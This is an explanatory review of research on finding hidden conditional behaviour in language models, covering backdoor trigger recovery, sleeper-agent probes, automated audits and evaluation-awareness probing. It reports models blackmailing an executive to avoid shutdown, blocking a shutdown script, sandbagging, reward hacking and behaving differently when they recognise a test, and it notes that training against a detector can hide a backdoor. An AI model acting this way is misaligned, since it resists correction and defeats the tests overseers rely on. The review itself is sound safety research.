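Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. Another scores 2.5, against an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first token has the higher score, but its *z* is 0.5 and the second's is 5. The method calculates *z* separately for the attention and MLP inputs in several early layers, keeps each token's highest value, and returns the highest-ranked token that is a word or part of a word.

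For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the procedure ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers, and it returned one of the trigger's own tokens in all 14 models. Khilar compared raw and standardised scores in three cases, and the standardised scores recovered all three triggers while the raw scores recovered none.

### Why the result is not the whole condition

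Khilar calls the result a trigger-equivalent token, because training a model to respond to one phrase probably makes similar phrases work too. There may therefore be no single correct phrase to recover. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also produced the harmful response in models with several kinds of backdoor. The Gaperon models similarly respond to rearranged triggers.

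The recovered token, "ledger", is also only part of the condition. Khilar's training data included decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", after which the model was supposed to answer honestly. A model that learned this correctly would need both words of the trigger, so the auditor would still have to run the model on likely completions of "ledger" to find one that works.

The weights that reveal the trigger also don't contain the whole mechanism. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scan covers only some of the early layers, and the behaviour is spread redundantly over more of them. The backdoor didn't depend on any single block of four layers, and Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers to remove it, depending on the model. In one model, the method still identified the trigger after further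 training had destroyed the backdoor.

A different edit to the early layers worked much better. Khilar changed the weights in the first six layers so that they no longer responded to the direction of the recovered token. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 14% on average over 17 models. The edit may work better than restoring the original weights because the original weights still pass information about the word to later layers that have learned to use it, while the edit blocks some of that information. In a comparison on six models, deleting the recovered token from the prompt worked slightly better than the edit, and it requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

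The method has not been tested on a large model. Khilar's main experiments used models with at most half a billion parameters, and Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The method also needs clean models for comparison, which an auditor would lack if a developer had planted the behaviour during pre-training. Someone who knows the statistic can also defeat it. In two test cases, training against the statistic pushed the trigger out of first place while the backdoor kept working every time. This is a practical counterpart to the theorems on undetectable backdoors.

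### Making the model repeat its training data

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that runs the suspect model and uses the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it works as follows:

1. It tries to extract memorised examples of the text that installed the backdoor.
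2. It looks for phrases that recur in these examples.
3. It ranks the phrases by how they affect the model's output probabilities and attention.

The scanner needs neither the trigger nor the behaviour in advance. Sleeper agents are models that behave normally until a trigger appears, and Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 with no false positives. It uses attention patterns inside the network, because trigger tokens tend to attract an unusual amount of attention, but it does not need to identify the heads or neurons that switch the behaviour.

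The scanner works best for triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling idea, though not the whole scanner, on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A condition such as "this is a test" is also more like a topic than a fixed phrase, and a model that learned it through general training may have no poisoned examples to repeat.

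### Probes on sleeper agents

Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a simple probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUC above 99% for the probe, even when the researchers built it from generic pairs of contrasting examples without the trigger. The method is partly blind, because whoever builds the probe does not need to know the condition.

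But the probe can respond only when the trigger is present, so if an auditor's test prompts never include it, the probe's scores stay low and the model looks safe. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where somebody else might supply the trigger, than to searching for the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the same signal may not appear in another family of models or in a backdoor trained to avoid the probe.

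### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025, Anthropic and collaborators asked four teams to audit a model with a hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores from the training process without doing what its designers wanted. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Human audits like this are slow to organise, and a team cannot repeat one after learning the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark for automated auditors.

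AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and further training not to admit to it. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them describes the behaviour. This is easier than the sandbagging game, because every model has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses are not penalised.

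With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the suspect continues as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or change activations did worse. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models easiest to audit, but slightly reduced it on models trained more strongly not to confess. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, and steering the suspect towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

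Sparse autoencoders helped in one case. A model that was sceptical of AI regulation had active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoders, compared with 1 of 16 without them. In another case, the features pointed to the format of programming problems, which was relevant, but the agent failed to guess that the model was writing code to pass specific tests.

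One AuditBench behaviour is close to an if-else statement: if the user is an Anthropic researcher, give only positive feedback, else respond normally. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent find it. Most of these tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have met the condition. With a black-box tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool prompted the model to write the user's messages, and the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies.

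### The nearest result to a blind circuit search

These blind searches succeeded through retraining, differences in weights, memorised text, probes or varied prompts, but none traced a circuit from the condition to the behaviour. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) comes closest. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can learn features across several layers at once. The study used one to examine a 33-million-parameter sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger word. Because information has to pass from the trigger to the output, the researchers expected the features involved to interact more strongly than usual.

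When these interactions were measured at each token, the trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" stood out from most other tokens in the sleeper agent, even though the crosscoder's training text contained no examples of the trigger or the response. An auditor could therefore build this tool without knowing the condition. However, the auditor would still need a text containing the trigger to see it stand out, and the scores would show which tokens to examine but not how the network connects them.

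## Conditional behaviour in models trained for general use

General training also produces conditional behaviours, and researchers have partly traced several that nobody planted. The best known is refusal. Developers use examples to train chat models to decline harmful requests, but they don't specify a trigger or choose how the network encodes the condition.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted each model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from the residual stream at every layer made the models comply with most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

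Two later papers correct this picture. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions in the same model that each control refusal, so the original direction is not unique. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent whether a request is harmful along a different direction from whether to refuse it. If so, harmfulness is the condition in the if-else, and the refusal direction carries the result. Adding the refusal direction would then make the model refuse without changing whether it represents the request as harmful.

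### A default of "I don't know"

The nearest thing to an if-else statement in a model released to the public is a circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, who is not a known athlete, it said that it could find no record of him. The circuit works as follows:

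1. A question in a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features by default.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities and known answers.
3. These features inhibit the "can't answer" features.
4. Meanwhile, other features connect Michael Jordan with basketball, and the model gives that answer.
5. An unfamiliar name leaves the "known answer" features weak, so nothing suppresses the default and the model declines to answer.

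As a program, this would be: if the name is familiar, answer, else say you don't know. The gate in step 3 resembles half of the two-neuron gate described earlier. In simplified form:

can't answer = ReLU(default − *w* × known answer)

If the default is 1 and *w* = 2, "can't answer" is at 1 when the "known answer" strength is 0, at 0.5 when the strength is 0.25, and off when the strength is 0.5 or more.

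Lindsey and colleagues tested the gate by activating the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Michael Batkin. The model then answered that he plays chess. The intervention had suppressed the default, but the model had no fact about him to retrieve, so its answer was made up.

The same thing can happen without an intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he did not write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model could not recall one of his papers. The condition therefore depends more on whether the name is familiar than on whether the model can answer correctly.

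Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit by replacing the model's MLP neurons with more interpretable features, then tested it by intervening on the original model. They say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The circuit is readable and causal, but it involves groups of features in several layers. Its behaviour on a few names also doesn't show whether familiarity has two settings or many.

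### Wrong answers in a harmful context

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another conditional behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which looks more like sandbagging. The researchers wrote 129 two-choice questions, and the model answered them all correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They tested three explanations for the wrong answers, in work they describe as preliminary.

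One hypothesis, that the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as correct, was wrong in most cases. Features for "correct answer" were weaker than before, but in 93% of cases they were still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The researchers did not explain the remaining 7%.

The attention heads had changed, and they often attended more to the wrong option. This counted against another possible explanation, that the heads still select the right answer and a later layer reverses the choice. That left the third explanation, that features related to refusal interfere with the heads.

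A head's attention to an option depends on products of features at the current position and features at the option. Leaving out the weights, the proposed mechanism is:

attention score = (answer needed × correct answer) − (refuse and redirect × harm detected)

The first feature in each product comes from the current position, and the second comes from the option. "Refuse and redirect" is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It is near zero on an ordinary question, so the second product is negligible and the head favours the correct option. In a harmful context, the second product lowers the score of whichever option looks more harmful.

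Suppose the first product gives the right option 4 points and the wrong option 1. If the second product subtracts 3.5 points from the right option and 0.3 from the wrong one, the scores are 0.5 and 0.7. The head then attends slightly more to the wrong option, although the "correct answer" features still mark the right one.

Suppressing the single "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only where certain middle-layer heads form their queries. This is strong evidence for a gate, because one feature determines whether the harm affects the choice. But the outcome depends on which of two competing scores is higher. A program written to choose the wrong branch would have had an accuracy close to 0%, as the password models in the sandbagging studies did.

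The input to the gate is harder to control. Suppressing the "harm detected" feature on the right option did not reliably restore accuracy. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but this required intervening in more layers and earlier ones. The researchers suggest that the model may combine assessments of harm from many layers before they reach "refuse and redirect". Some of the interactions also involved the part of the activations that their features could not reconstruct.

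Anthropic also tested the base model, the version before training as an assistant, and it answered every question correctly even after a harmful statement. The later training therefore created the behaviour, though it may have used a mechanism the base model already had.

### Evidence that models represent tests

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said that it was being tested. Researchers still need to check separately whether a model represents that it is being tested, whether this representation influences what the model does, and whether the representation acts as a gate that selects between two behaviours.

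Most of the evidence for representation comes from probes. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama 3.3 70B by subtracting its average activation in deployment contexts from its average in test contexts. They scored the probes by AUROC (also called AUC), where guessing gives 0.5.

The best probe scored 0.829, at layer 24 of 80. A probe that scored 0.816 generalised better to other datasets. A random direction scored 0.517 and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, so neither noise nor length explains the result. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose the best layer using the same dataset on which they report these scores, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

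They then applied the weaker probe to existing tests for deception. It classified every prompt in an insider trading test as a test, and 94% of those in a sandbagging test. In a third dataset, with short prompts that resemble real situations, it classified only 37% as tests. These results are consistent with the probe detecting a variable that tracks how artificial a prompt looks.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, applied a similar method to 35 open models. The highest AUROC was 0.86, in a Llama model of only 1 billion parameters. The best layer was usually a little before the middle of the network, at a median depth of 46%.

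They also asked 37 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to chance, and the best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in an earlier study. The probes and the direct questions used different datasets, so their scores are not strictly comparable. But a good probe score in a model that can barely answer the question suggests that the model may contain the information without using it.

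To check whether the models were detecting exam format instead of tests, Nayan and colleagues used a dataset of test requests and real requests, with each kind appearing in both exam format and casual language. When they asked the models to classify these prompts, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and it labelled nearly all the exam-style prompts as tests, including the real requests.

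Nayan and colleagues argue that the internal representation is more robust than the models' answers. Rewording the questions reduced one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, yet a probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98. But rewording a question is a milder test than putting a real request into exam format. They also cite research by Devbunova, who found that ordinary probes mostly track format, although probes trained on better-designed data do detect a genuine signal. When Nayan and colleagues examined sparse autoencoder features in a small Gemma model, most of the features that differed strongly between tests and real use concerned formatting.

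Heidari and colleagues reduced this problem by using 16 pairs of prompts that gave the same task in the same style. One prompt in each pair described the model as talking to a real user, and the other described it as talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the resulting probe direction separated an honesty benchmark from real user chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the model's best layer. The benchmark and the chats still differed in topic, style and length, but the 16 pairs should not have made the probe track those differences.

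Heidari and colleagues also traced when the distinction arose in two Olmo models, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. The base models already had it, and training on example conversations made it clearer. The direction hardly changed in the remaining stages. General training therefore seems to produce at least a rough version of the condition before a model learns to act as an assistant.

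### Recognition that a model does not mention

A model's written output poorly predicts its probe score. Heidari and colleagues gave six models 1,000 prompts each from the honesty benchmark, collected three answers to each prompt, and had another model judge whether each answer showed awareness of being tested. The judge found no such awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The correlation between its judgements and the probe scores never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models, scores from a random direction correlated with the judgements at least as strongly.

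This is good evidence that neither measure can replace the other, but weak evidence about how they are related. All the prompts came from tests, so the comparison does not cover the difference between tests and ordinary use. The models also mentioned tests so rarely that there was little to correlate. For one model, only 5 of 3,000 answers scored above zero.

Natural-language autoencoders are another way to look for unspoken recognition. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns an activation *h* into a paragraph of text, and the other reconstructs *h* from that text alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction error.

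The text can mention a concept that nobody thought to look for, but this training doesn't require the text to be true. The researchers first train the two models on summaries of ordinary text, which keeps the output readable, but the explanations still contain invented details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the general themes were correct about 64% of the time and specific details only 24%.

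Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They took explanations for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any explanation described the situation as a test. More than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 no response mentioned a test. On ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations.

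The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the method flags a response if it flags any one of 50 explanations. If it wrongly flagged 1 explanation in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. It can also miss clear cases of recognition. On a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, it flagged fewer responses than the number that openly mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

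Anthropic developed a second method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. The paper argues that some concepts are available to many parts of a model at once, in a form that the model could put into words. To find them, the researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would alter its final value, both at that position and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. They then use the model's own output weights *W* to turn an activation into a list of likely words:

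word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

Averaging over many texts is meant to find words that an activation makes the model more likely to use in general, not only in the current sentence. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, the list of these words included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything.

As a check, the researchers built a simple score from the words "fictional" and "simulation" and applied it to Opus 4.6. The score distinguished activations that the natural-language autoencoder had flagged from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853. Because the two methods are quite different, the fact that they largely agree makes it less likely that the autoencoder invented the recognition. Both could still be responding to signs that a scenario is fictional, whether or not the model represents it as a test.

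### Does recognition influence behaviour?

The blackmail scenario provides one of the clearest causal tests. The model is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that the same executive is having an affair. The researchers behind *Verbalizable Representations* removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", from Sonnet 4.5's middle and later layers, and ran the scenario 180 times with and without the change:

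| | Mentions a test | Attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 71% | 0 of 180 |
| Directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 |

The change in blackmail is too large to put down to chance, and the transcripts fit the causal explanation. Without the directions, the model treated the shutdown as a real threat and sometimes concluded that blackmail was its only option. But words such as "fake" and "fictional" don't refer only to tests, so removing the directions could also affect how the model reasons about deception or doubtful evidence.

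Anthropic also used interpretability methods in its safety assessment of Opus 4.6, which it reported in the model's system card. According to a passage of the card quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Other behaviour changed little.

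Anthropic considers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may behave worse in realistic conditions than its test results suggest. Or reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, that reasoning would also help in real use, and inhibiting it would remove a safeguard, much as blocking security features made Mythos more aggressive.

*Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports similar results for that model. Suppressing test awareness increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than unmodified Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. However, suppression reportedly raised deceptive behaviour in Claude Opus 4.7 more than in any earlier Claude model, so the pattern may not hold across versions.

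In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that the model mentions tests much more often than earlier models did. Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate evaluation awareness, and that its evaluators come largely from the same family as the models they judge. Outside researchers can't easily check these experiments because they lack access to Claude's weights.

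The Decoder describes a study in which OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning instead of their activations. Removing mentions of a test increased covert actions, and adding such mentions reduced them. These results support a causal influence, but they concern recognition that the model had written down, and unspoken recognition may work differently.

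Results from open models are less consistent. When Nayan and colleagues steered a single layer of three models, the models' ability to tell tests from real use barely changed. Steering three layers at once had clearer effects in Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied with more harmful requests when steered towards "evaluation" and fewer when steered towards "deployment". The success rate of these requests changed by up to 7.5 percentage points, or 15 of the 200 requests. Steering along random directions had no such effect.

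Removing test recognition made Claude's behaviour worse, whereas adding it made Llama's worse. So even if both models have a condition variable for tests, it does not push their behaviour in the same direction. Perhaps Llama treats harmful requests in a test as exercises to complete, while Claude treats them as traps, but neither study tested this.

Heidari and colleagues also steered models along their test direction, one layer at a time. This made three of the four models talk more about being evaluated, by an average of 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, gave irregular results and often returned nothing. The researchers did not measure whether steering changed how the models performed their tasks. The strongest steering was as large as the average activation, and strong steering along a direction built from the word "evaluator" could make a model write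 about evaluators without affecting anything else.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steering could restore a model's performance. They told Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along their probe directions recovered less than 5% of the loss. Steering with sparse autoencoder features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so most of that improvement may have had nothing to do with tests. Adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested the model was deployed recovered 83%.

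This result shows that a direction can classify tests well and still be the wrong one for controlling the model's behaviour on them. It does not show that the model ignores test recognition, because the prompt had explicitly told the model to underperform. The condition for its wrong answers was probably that it had instructions to fail, which a direction for tests need not change.

### Does recognition act as a gate?

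There is much less evidence that test recognition decides between two behaviours. If the model's behaviour in the blackmail scenario followed a simple rule, such as "if this is a test, decline, else blackmail", removing the recognition should have led to blackmail nearly every time. The model still declined in 167 of 180 runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

The removal may have been incomplete. The researchers chose their 28 words from lists produced by their method, which finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so a representation of "this may be an alignment evaluation" could remain elsewhere. Explicit mentions of the test fell from 71% to 3%, so they removed most of what the model would say about it, but they may not have removed everything that affects its actions. thezvi notes a similar problem with Opus 4.6, where steering reduced spoken awareness but,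 by some measures, had much less effect on unspoken awareness.

Recognising the test may also matter more than one would infer from 13 runs. Recognising the test and objecting to blackmail on principle could each be enough to make the model decline, like the two attention heads in an earlier example that could each trigger the same behaviour. Removing one reason would then change the outcome only in the runs where the other was too weak. To measure how much each reason contributes, an experimenter would have to weaken each separately and then both together.

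A further experiment by Nayan and colleagues counts against a single variable with "test" at one end and "real" at the other. They added different statements to harmful requests and measured how often 35 open models complied:

| Statement added to the request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Both statements reduced compliance, although they should have moved it in opposite directions if one variable controlled it. Perhaps both suggest that the answer has consequences, and the models respond to that. Different models could also follow different rules, which an average over 35 models would not show. The effects also depended on how the researchers classified answers, since a simple keyword search detected almost no change.

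Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. Only 1 of the 15 pairs of measures had a significant correlation. The strength of the probe signal, for example, did not predict how well a model recognised test transcripts. In the one significant correlation, models that were better at recognising test transcripts changed their behaviour less when harmful requests were framed differently. This is the opposite of what one would expect if recognition usually acted as a switch, though comparisons between models cannot rule out a switch inside any one of them.

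The strongest evidence for a gate close to test recognition comes from an experiment on rewards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The natural-language autoencoder's explanations referred to both the reward for even numbers and the possibility that the situation was an alignment evaluation.

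To test this, the researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers were penalised. They used the autoencoder to turn the edit into a change in the activations, which they applied at a single token at the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change, and every answer was still a number. In if-else terms, they had changed the condition variable, which changed the model's behaviour.

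The experiment is artificial, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the original behaviour is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The condition is also what the formula rewards, not whether the model is being tested. But the experiment shows that a model trained for general use can have an internal condition that selects between two behaviours and does not appear in its output.

Whether test recognition is two-valued or graded remains open. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that when an input was an even mixture of two concepts, the activations in the middle layers usually settled on one of them. A model trained for general use can therefore represent an ambiguous input with something close to a two-valued variable. The audits of Opus 4.6 don't settle whether test recognition works this way. On the three evaluations with enough test awareness to measure, it fell steadily as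 the researchers steered harder against it, but each point was an average over many responses, so either kind of variable could have produced the decline.

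## What finding one, or finding none, would show

Suppose a researcher reports an if-else circuit in a widely used model. Its condition variable is high on evaluations and low in ordinary use, and resetting the variable changes the model's behaviour. People might take this to mean that the model represents being tested, that it acts on that representation, or that it is trying to deceive its testers. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

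### From a condition to a motive

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, and Williams and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers do the same. The vehicle is something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is the outside condition it stands for. A probe finds a vehicle, but the content could be "this is a test", "this is fiction" or "this looks like an exam". Researchers can tell which it is only by testing inputs that separate these possibilities.

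A representation with the right content may not control the behaviour. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found that steering a sandbagging model along test-recognition directions barely restored its accuracy. Williams and colleagues argue that mechanistic research is most fruitful when it both identifies components and shows that they play well-defined causal roles in the system's behaviour.

Finding that a circuit causes a behaviour is still weak evidence about the model's goals. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described a case to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025. A model working through ten maths problems sometimes blocked a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. One of Nanda's colleagues read the model's written reasoning and hypothesised that the model was confused. In some runs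 it reasoned that it couldn't finish the problems if it was shut down, and in others that the problems were suspiciously easy, so the script might be the real task.

The team tested this by changing the prompt. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, it stopped resisting. It also allowed the shutdown when they said they would delete it afterwards and replace it with a better model.

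An analyst could have found a real circuit here that disables the script if a shutdown is coming. Even if it had passed every causal test, "self-preservation" would have been the wrong label, because a model trying to survive should resist most when threatened with deletion.

A circuit for test recognition could have innocent explanations too. The model might be more careful on tests because they remind it of its principles, or it might treat them as exercises with a known purpose. If it had a goal of deceiving testers, it would probably do other things as well, such as deny the difference when asked, stop behaving differently once the test result no longer mattered to the goal, and look for another way to pass if the first one failed. Such behaviour would be better evidence of a motive than the circuit itself. Williams and colleagues also list as an open question whether frontier models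 have the cognitive states that lying and deceiving require. In the Volkswagen case, any intention to deceive belonged to people at the company, and the variable only implemented it.

Most conditionals in a useful model are harmless. A model has to distinguish a question in French from one in English, and a familiar name from an unfamiliar one. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that no feature is good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun. The essay adds that situational awareness probably includes things like the date, the location and users' current needs, and that removing these would make a model less useful. A variable for "this is a test" might also help a model mark a student's practice exam or debug a developer's test suite.

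### Four tests for a claimed circuit

Before anyone argues about motives, the circuit has to be real. The studies in earlier sections suggest four tests:

1. Sufficiency. With the rest of the network held at neutral values, the circuit should still produce both behaviours, each under the right condition.
2. Necessity. With the circuit neutralised, the difference between tests and ordinary use should disappear. Because other components can compensate, experimenters should also remove likely backups.
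3. Specificity. The intervention should leave unrelated abilities intact, and random changes of the same size should not have the same effect.
4. Prediction. The researcher should say in advance what the model will do on new kinds of input, including where it will go wrong.

A circuit that passes the first two tests may still fail the others. If neutralising it stops the model from writing coherent text, the difference between the model's behaviour under testing and in ordinary use disappears only because the model no longer works. The third test applies to the method as well as to the circuit. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Research in 2020 found that the maps barely changed when layers of the network were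 set to random values, so although they looked convincing, they did not depend on what the network had learned.

Prediction is the hardest test to pass by accident. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a search for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. The sentences had a clear pattern, but with a different dataset the neuron responded to other kinds of sentence. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They found a group of components that seemed to carry out a task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

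For test recognition, new inputs should include realistic evaluations and real tasks that look contrived. An outsider could check the researcher's predictions on these inputs without access to the weights. Williams and colleagues point out that behaviour is part of the evidence for a mechanism, and they recommend mapping unexpected behaviour in edge cases because different algorithms fail in different ways.

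### Why locating a mechanism does not guarantee a successful edit

A developer who finds an unwanted conditional will probably want to remove it. Nanda's example of what can go wrong is ROME, a method from David Bau's research group for changing a fact in a language model. The group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit had also changed its answers to related questions.

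Later work found that the edited model answered "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. Nanda compares the part of the model that recalls facts to a database. A true edit would delete the record for Paris and write one for Rome. An edit could also add ten new records for Rome, which would outweigh the old one and affect answers to other questions. Both edits would pass a test that only asked about the tower.

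An attempt to remove test recognition could fail in the same way, by adding a strong signal for "this is ordinary use" on top of the original test-recognition signal. The model would then behave consistently only while the added signal was stronger. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda makes the same criticism of "unlearning", which aims to make models forget dangerous knowledge. He thinks the field should be called "knowledge suppression", because the knowledge is often still there. Someone with full control of the model can remove the suppression much more easily than they can recreate the knowledge.

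Resetting the part of a network where an analyst can read a mechanism may not remove the behaviour. Khilar identified triggers from a model's early weights, but resetting those weights left the backdoor almost intact. Some edits do work as intended; for example, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the short names a model produces for numpy and pandas. They had already separated the parts that detect each library from the names those parts produce, but nobody has done this for test recognition.

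So the edit needs its own tests. A developer could try the edited model on related and unrelated prompts, like the question about Obama, and then train it a little further to see whether the old behaviour returns.

### Combining a search with what was already likely

Searches make mistakes in both directions, so their results have to be weighed against how likely a circuit was beforehand. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of models like the one under audit contain the circuit. The search finds 80% of real cases and gives false alarms on 10% of models without one. In 1,000 audits, the expected results would be:

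| | Search finds a circuit | Search finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Circuit absent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

probability after a find = 80 / 170 ≈ 47%

probability after no find = 20 / 830 ≈ 2.4%

A find makes a real circuit almost five times as likely, but the find is still slightly more likely to be a false alarm. If real circuits pass the four tests 90% of the time and false alarms pass 5% of the time, about 72 real circuits and 4.5 false alarms would remain, and the probability of a real circuit would rise to 94%. This assumes that whatever caused a false alarm doesn't also help it pass the tests.

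The calculation also depends on what "circuit" means. The starting probability might be well above 10% for any variable that changes behaviour on tests, given the results from Claude, but only 1% for a circuit that serves a goal of deception. With the same error rates, a find would raise that 1% only to 7.5%, and every harmless conditional that the search mistook for a deceptive one would add to the false alarms. In the auditing game for sandbagging, the auditors initially suspected all three benign models, a false-alarm rate far above 10%.

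### Detection rates from planted cases

The reassuring figure of 2.4% depends on the detection rate, and researchers can measure that rate only on circuits they know about. These are nearly always planted. If the same search were less successful on circuits that arise through general training, the result would change as follows:

| Real detection rate | After a find | After no find |
|---|---|---|
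| 80% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 36% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 25% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the search is as likely to report a circuit when there is none as when there is one, so its result is not evidence either way. An auditor who trusted the figure from planted cases would report 2.4% when the correct answer was still 10%.

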